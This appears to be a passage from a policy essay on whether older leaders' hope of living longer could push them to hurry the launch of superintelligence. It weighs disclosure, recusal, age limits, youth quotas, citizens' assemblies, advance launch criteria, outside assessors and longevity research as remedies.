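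Companies have also shown how much harder it is to slow down alone. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models, partly because of pressure from investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each company would lose less of its position under a law that bound all of them.

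Karpf complained in September that Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt its existing practices. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is some evidence against this, because it is several times longer than Anthropic's own. Still, the company is helping to write rules it expects to be subject to, which is a good reason for Congress to take advice from others too.

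The harder problem would come when a company had met the conditions and officials allowed it to proceed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether, so his plan assumes that governments will eventually approve much more powerful models. If one of those models were a superintelligence, approving it would expose people in every country to the launch risk, though most of them had no part in choosing the government that approved it. Any survival stake American officials had would matter more then than at any earlier point, because they would be deciding whether to end the delay rather than whether to impose it.

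## What rules could reduce the conflict

A rule reduces this conflict if it makes decisions about the pace of AI development depend less on how long the decision-maker expects to live. Such a rule may still not be worth adopting, since it could reduce privacy, exclude experienced people or cause delays during which people die. Several popular proposals, including age limits, have other purposes, so wide support for them does not show that they would reduce this conflict.

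### Disclosing the stake

The usual first response to a conflict of interest is to make people disclose it. Disclosure doesn't remove the person's stake, so it helps only if others correct for the bias or the person behaves better because others know.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In their experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in full, 147 students guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed with the help of an adviser's written suggestion.

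Estimators guessed the value of jars worth $18.16 on average, and they always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some of the pairs with the second kind of adviser, a note in large type told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess | Estimator's average earnings per jar |
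|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |

When their conflict of interest was secret, advisers suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates, compared with $7.10 above when it was disclosed. They may have inflated their advice because they expected estimators to discount it, or because they felt it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned. Estimators seemed to trust the disclosed advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their typical error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. The average guess in the last row looks almost perfect only because high and low guesses cancelled out.

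The students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. A second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices, largely avoided this problem. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when their conflict was secret and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price study and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. Her replication alone showed little effect on advisees, but when she combined its data with the original study's, she found that disclosure left them with less money.

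Disclosure can backfire, but Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it could reduce bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A leader who sincerely underestimates launch risk because he hopes to live longer would be much harder to correct for.

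A decision-maker's age is usually public already, so disclosing it would add nothing. Disclosing his health would reveal more about his survival stake. In Change Research's *Voters Back Age Limits for Government Officials* (2026), a July survey of 2,006 registered voters, 86% wanted elected officials over a certain age to publish regular health and cognitive evaluations. These would mainly help voters judge whether an official was fit for the job, though they might also reveal a fatal illness. Officials might avoid seeing a doctor if the results had to be published. Voters would also have trouble using the information. If a senator with heart failure put launch risk at 5%, nobody would know whether to adjust that to 6% or 15% to account for his illness.

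Longevity investments are a better subject for disclosure. Members of Congress already have to report their shares, but the head of a private company usually does not, and the public learned of Altman's stake in Retro Biosciences from a magazine. Investors can also avoid this kind of conflict, which seems to make disclosure much more useful. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let 101 advisers choose between a payment scheme with a conflict of interest and one without. When their choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted scheme, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. Under disclosure, 35% of the people they advised got the right answer, compared with 14% when the choice stayed secret.

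In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers no choice about having a conflict of interest, and disclosing it made their advice worse. A leader's wish to live longer is closer to that case, because the leader cannot get rid of it. Having to declare the wish might make the leader feel freer to argue for faster AI development.

### Recusal and selling shares

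Recusal cannot completely remove the conflict of interest, because everyone alive has a stake in the launch date, including whoever would take over the decision.

American judges faced a similar difficulty in *United States v. Will* (1980), when a group of federal judges argued that Congress had unlawfully blocked pay rises for judges in four successive years. Every federal judge who might have heard the case had an interest in the result. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule of necessity, an old principle under which a judge with a personal interest must decide a case if nobody else can. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes a shorter version, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The justices ruled for the judges on two of the years and against them on the other two.

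An AI launch differs from that case because the judges all stood to gain from higher pay, whereas the launch date that benefits someone most depends on their age. If everyone over 70 stepped aside, the decision would pass to younger people with a personal interest in waiting.

Recusal makes more sense for somebody with an unusually large stake. Suppose a company director is dying and has told colleagues that he expects superintelligence to save him. The other directors could vote on the launch without him, so the rule of necessity would not require him to take part. The board would lose his knowledge for one decision, which is a small loss. But a recusal rule would work only if he disclosed his hopes, and it would give him a reason to keep quiet about them.

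Shares in longevity companies are easier to deal with because an executive can sell them and prove it, but selling them wouldn't remove the executive's wish to live longer. A strict ban on such shares could also do some harm by discouraging rich people in AI from funding research on ageing.

### Age limits

Change Research found that 83% of voters wanted a maximum age for members of Congress and 79% wanted one for the presidency. In an NPR/PBS News/Marist poll of 1,322 adults in April 2026, about eight in ten supported age limits, with little difference between generations (Michigan Public, *In new poll, Americans voice broad bipartisan support for age caps*, 2026). Dent and Merica (2026), in *Congress is getting older, and Americans aren't happy*, attribute the support partly to worries about the health and sharpness of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. None of these polls included questions about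 AI.

North Dakota has gone furthest on age limits. In June 2024, its voters approved a ban on electing to Congress anyone who could turn 81 by the end of the year before their term ends. The certified result was 60.84% in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Initiated Measure 1, Congressional Age Limits Initiative (June 2024)*.

North Dakota's age limit for congressional candidates is probably unconstitutional. In *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that states cannot add to the Constitution's qualifications for Congress. Mary Steurer, who covered the North Dakota vote, notes that the justices cited that case in March 2024, when they ruled that states could not keep Trump off the ballot. But a challenger would have to show that the age limit harmed them, as Dura explains in *North Dakota voters just approved an age limit for congressional candidates*.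 Neither of the state's senators would reach 81 during another term, so neither has an obvious reason to sue soon. If the courts strike down the limit, the measure requires ballots to show how old each candidate would be at the end of the term.

A national age limit would need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. Members of Congress have little enthusiasm for one. Dent and Merica report that even a proposed amendment on term limits, which more members favor, had only 115 sponsors in the House and 19 in the Senate. Mitch McConnell has responded to such proposals by saying that elections already limit terms.

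An age limit of about 80 would do little to reduce the conflict. On the worked example's assumptions, a male politician in typical health for his profession starts to prefer an immediate launch at about 79. A limit of 70 would exclude people who want to launch at once, but a 69-year-old would still want a much shorter wait than a 45-year-old. Among people who support a limit, 61% told Change Research they would set it at 70 or 65. The rule would also remove Bernie Sanders, who wants AI to slow down, and would not apply to the company heads in their forties who decide when to train and release models.

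Age limits could also strengthen the legacy motive. A senator who knows she must leave at 70 has a deadline for achieving something and no further election to worry about.

A better argument for age limits, unrelated to wanting to live longer, is that deaths in office can affect close votes. Craig (2026), in *Age Limits for Federal Office Are Wildly Popular*, points out that the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote in May 2025, shortly after Gerry Connolly died in office at 75. That version of the bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate later removed. Two other Democrats, aged 70 and 77, had died earlier that year, and their seats were still empty. Republican leaders might have found more votes if they had needed them, but these deaths may well have helped a bill that favoured faster AI. North Dakota's limit would not have excluded any of the three.

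Companies could set their own age limits. American age discrimination law generally protects workers over 40, but it lets a company require a senior executive to retire at 65 if the pension is large enough. A board could use this exception with a hired chief executive, but it would have much more trouble with a founder who controls the votes. The law does not apply to outside investors.

### Youth quotas and weighted votes

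A youth quota reserves seats for young people without barring anyone for being old. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure has defended such quotas in parliaments. She thinks young members make a parliament more likely to consider young people's interests, and that their presence helps show that the young are equal citizens.

Existing quotas are small. Rwanda reserves two of the 80 seats in its lower house for youth representatives. If the US House reserved 44 of its 435 seats for young people, and members with an average age of 30 replaced members with an average age of 58, the average age of the House would fall by less than three years. The newcomers could still raise questions nobody else had thought to ask, which matters most on a new subject like the launch date. But they would have few votes and little seniority, and party leaders might pick the most obedient candidates.

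Other proposals would change the electorate. In a 1998 article, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs examined several ways to make voters take more account of the future, including taking the vote away from the elderly and giving parents extra votes for their children. William MacAskill suggested in 2019 that younger people's votes could count for more, because younger people will live with the results for longer. In his illustration, people aged 18 to 27 get six times the voting weight of people aged 68 and over, with weights falling in steps between. He estimated that this would lower the median American voter's age from 55 to 40.

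In the worked example, a self-interested man of 55 would wait six or seven years, and one of 40 about thirteen. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone now alive would wait about nine. Weighted voting would therefore change the wait from slightly too short for the living population to too long. People who want voters to stand in for future generations might accept this, because those generations' interests favour a much longer wait.

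Real voters may not behave like the men in the example. Older Americans are more cautious about superhuman AI than younger ones, so giving extra weight to young people's votes might speed up AI development.

### The charge of age discrimination

Rules like these treat people differently because of their age, whether or not a particular old person wants to hurry AI development. The usual reply is Daniels's point that most people pass through every age, which is not true of race or sex. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976 when it upheld a Massachusetts law that made state police officers retire at 50.

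The reply works fairly well for a seat in Congress. A woman who has to leave at 75 could have run at 45, when the rule may have helped her by opening up seats. The reply works less well when a rule is new. If weighted voting began next year, a man of 70 would lose influence without ever having had the extra votes of a young person. As with Daniels's age limit on treatment, the reply works worst for a launch, because a launch happens only once.

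Age rules would be crude, because age is only a rough guide to how strong a personal stake someone has in AI arriving soon enough to extend their life. People may accept crude rules where individual assessment is impossible, as they do with the voting age. But the evidence that older leaders speed up AI development is so thin that it would be hard to justify excluding them on this ground alone.

### Assemblies drawn by lot

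A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the country allow abortion, and voters agreed by about two to one the following year. In 2024, a panel of 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium discussed what Europe should do about AI.

An assembly of 100 American adults would have about 23 members aged 65 or over and nearly 30 under 35. Each member would still have a personal stake in the launch date, but the mix of stakes would match the adult public's, unlike in Congress. No one would lose a career by recommending delay, and organisers could exclude people with large holdings in AI companies. Children could also have a say. In 2022, Ireland held a separate assembly on the loss of wildlife for 35 people aged 7 to 17.

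However, whoever chooses the experts would have a lot of influence, since most members would know little about launch risk beforehand. Members might also need to see secret test results that companies and governments would not want to share with 100 strangers. Governments can ignore an assembly's advice, and making that advice binding would hand a huge decision to people nobody elected. An assembly would be better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a question about values, than to judging whether a particular model meets that standard.

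### Criteria fixed in advance

Decision-makers could agree on the conditions for a launch before anyone knows when a model will meet them. Medical researchers similarly set the rules for stopping a drug trial before it begins, so that a hopeful sponsor cannot change them after seeing the results.

Bostrom gives a further reason to use conditions rather than a fixed date. He argues that when nobody knows how dangerous a system is, the best policy is to launch quickly if test results are good and delay longer if they are bad.

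Impatience could still affect the choice of conditions. In the worked example, a rule that allows a launch once the risk is below 10% means waiting about seven years, and a 5% threshold means waiting about thirteen. An older decision-maker could press for the looser rule, but he would have to argue for it openly and in advance, against people with different stakes, and he could not quietly relax the rule on launch day.

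Tests also leave room for judgement. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five and a system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, so a few passes would hardly distinguish them. Such tests are good at catching very dangerous systems, but someone who wanted to launch could still read an ambiguous result as encouraging.

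The timing of a delay matters too. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a very capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. Suppose six months of such work cut launch risk from 20% to 15%. The 75-year-old man would lose about 1.7% of his chance of a long life by waiting and gain about 6% from the lower risk, so he would want the pause as much as a younger man would. Short delays when safety work is most productive could remove much of the conflict between them without anyone giving up power.

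Bostrom warns that badly planned pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is pointless, and a temporary pause may become a permanent ban. An agreement should therefore specify the conditions for ending a pause as well as for starting one.

### Approval by outside assessors

Rules of this kind are stronger if the person who wants to launch a model doesn't decide whether it has passed. Amodei's proposed law would give that decision to government agencies or licensed outside testers.

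Suppose that three assessors each have a 20% chance of approving a launch they should have refused, and that their mistakes are independent. A single assessor would approve one bad launch in five. Requiring at least two of the three to approve would reduce that to about one in ten, and requiring all three would reduce it to less than one in a hundred. But if each assessor also had a 20% chance of refusing a launch that should have gone ahead, requiring all three to approve would block about half of the good launches, and people would die during the delay.

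If three assessors shared the same stake, or all relied on one company's account of its own tests, their mistakes would be correlated. A panel should include people of different ages who have no financial ties to the developer and can run their own tests. Its members would still have a stake in their own survival, but their interests would differ, and no single member could launch early.

### Life extension without superintelligence

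None of these rules reduces the survival stake, but better medicine could. If a treatment gave the 75-year-old in the worked example the death rates of a 45-year-old man, he would prefer to wait about eleven years before launching and would no longer disagree with the younger man. Even a treatment that halved his risk of dying would lead him to wait about two years instead of launching now.

Bostrom makes the same point about whole populations. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they might favour launching superintelligence in 50 years' time. Waiting that long would then carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. A reliable prospect of the treatment would give people a reason to be patient even before it existed.

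Some contributors to online AI safety forums have used this reasoning to argue for longevity research. They suggest that AI developers take risks partly because they expect to die of old age anyway, and that they would have more to lose if the research succeeded. Others reply that there is no evidence that a fear of ageing drives the AI race. The first step would be to ask developers what they want, since faster research on ageing would do little to slow someone who wants money or glory.

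Longer lives may not make people very patient. Bostrom models a case in which death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds just as the AI becomes ready. With his middle discount rate, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically. This is because much of the safety progress comes early, and people who expect a better life after the launch don't want to wait decades for it.

Time is the main practical obstacle. Bostrom doubts that medicine will lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and must then reach many people. One long-planned trial would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and follow them for six years to see whether it delays the diseases of old age. Even a good result would probably mean a modest benefit. If superintelligence is less than a decade away, longevity research will probably come too late to change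 anyone's mind about launching it.

Funding medical research to extend life could matter much more if superintelligence takes several decades, or if today's AI speeds up the research. Specialised systems that design drugs or proteins could bring some of the medical benefits forward without the launch of superintelligence, and older leaders who want treatment soon would have good reason to fund them. Unlike most of the other remedies, this research would be worth paying for even if no leader had ever hurried AI to live longer. But it could also keep the same people in charge for much longer, which would worsen the problem that age limits are meant to solve.
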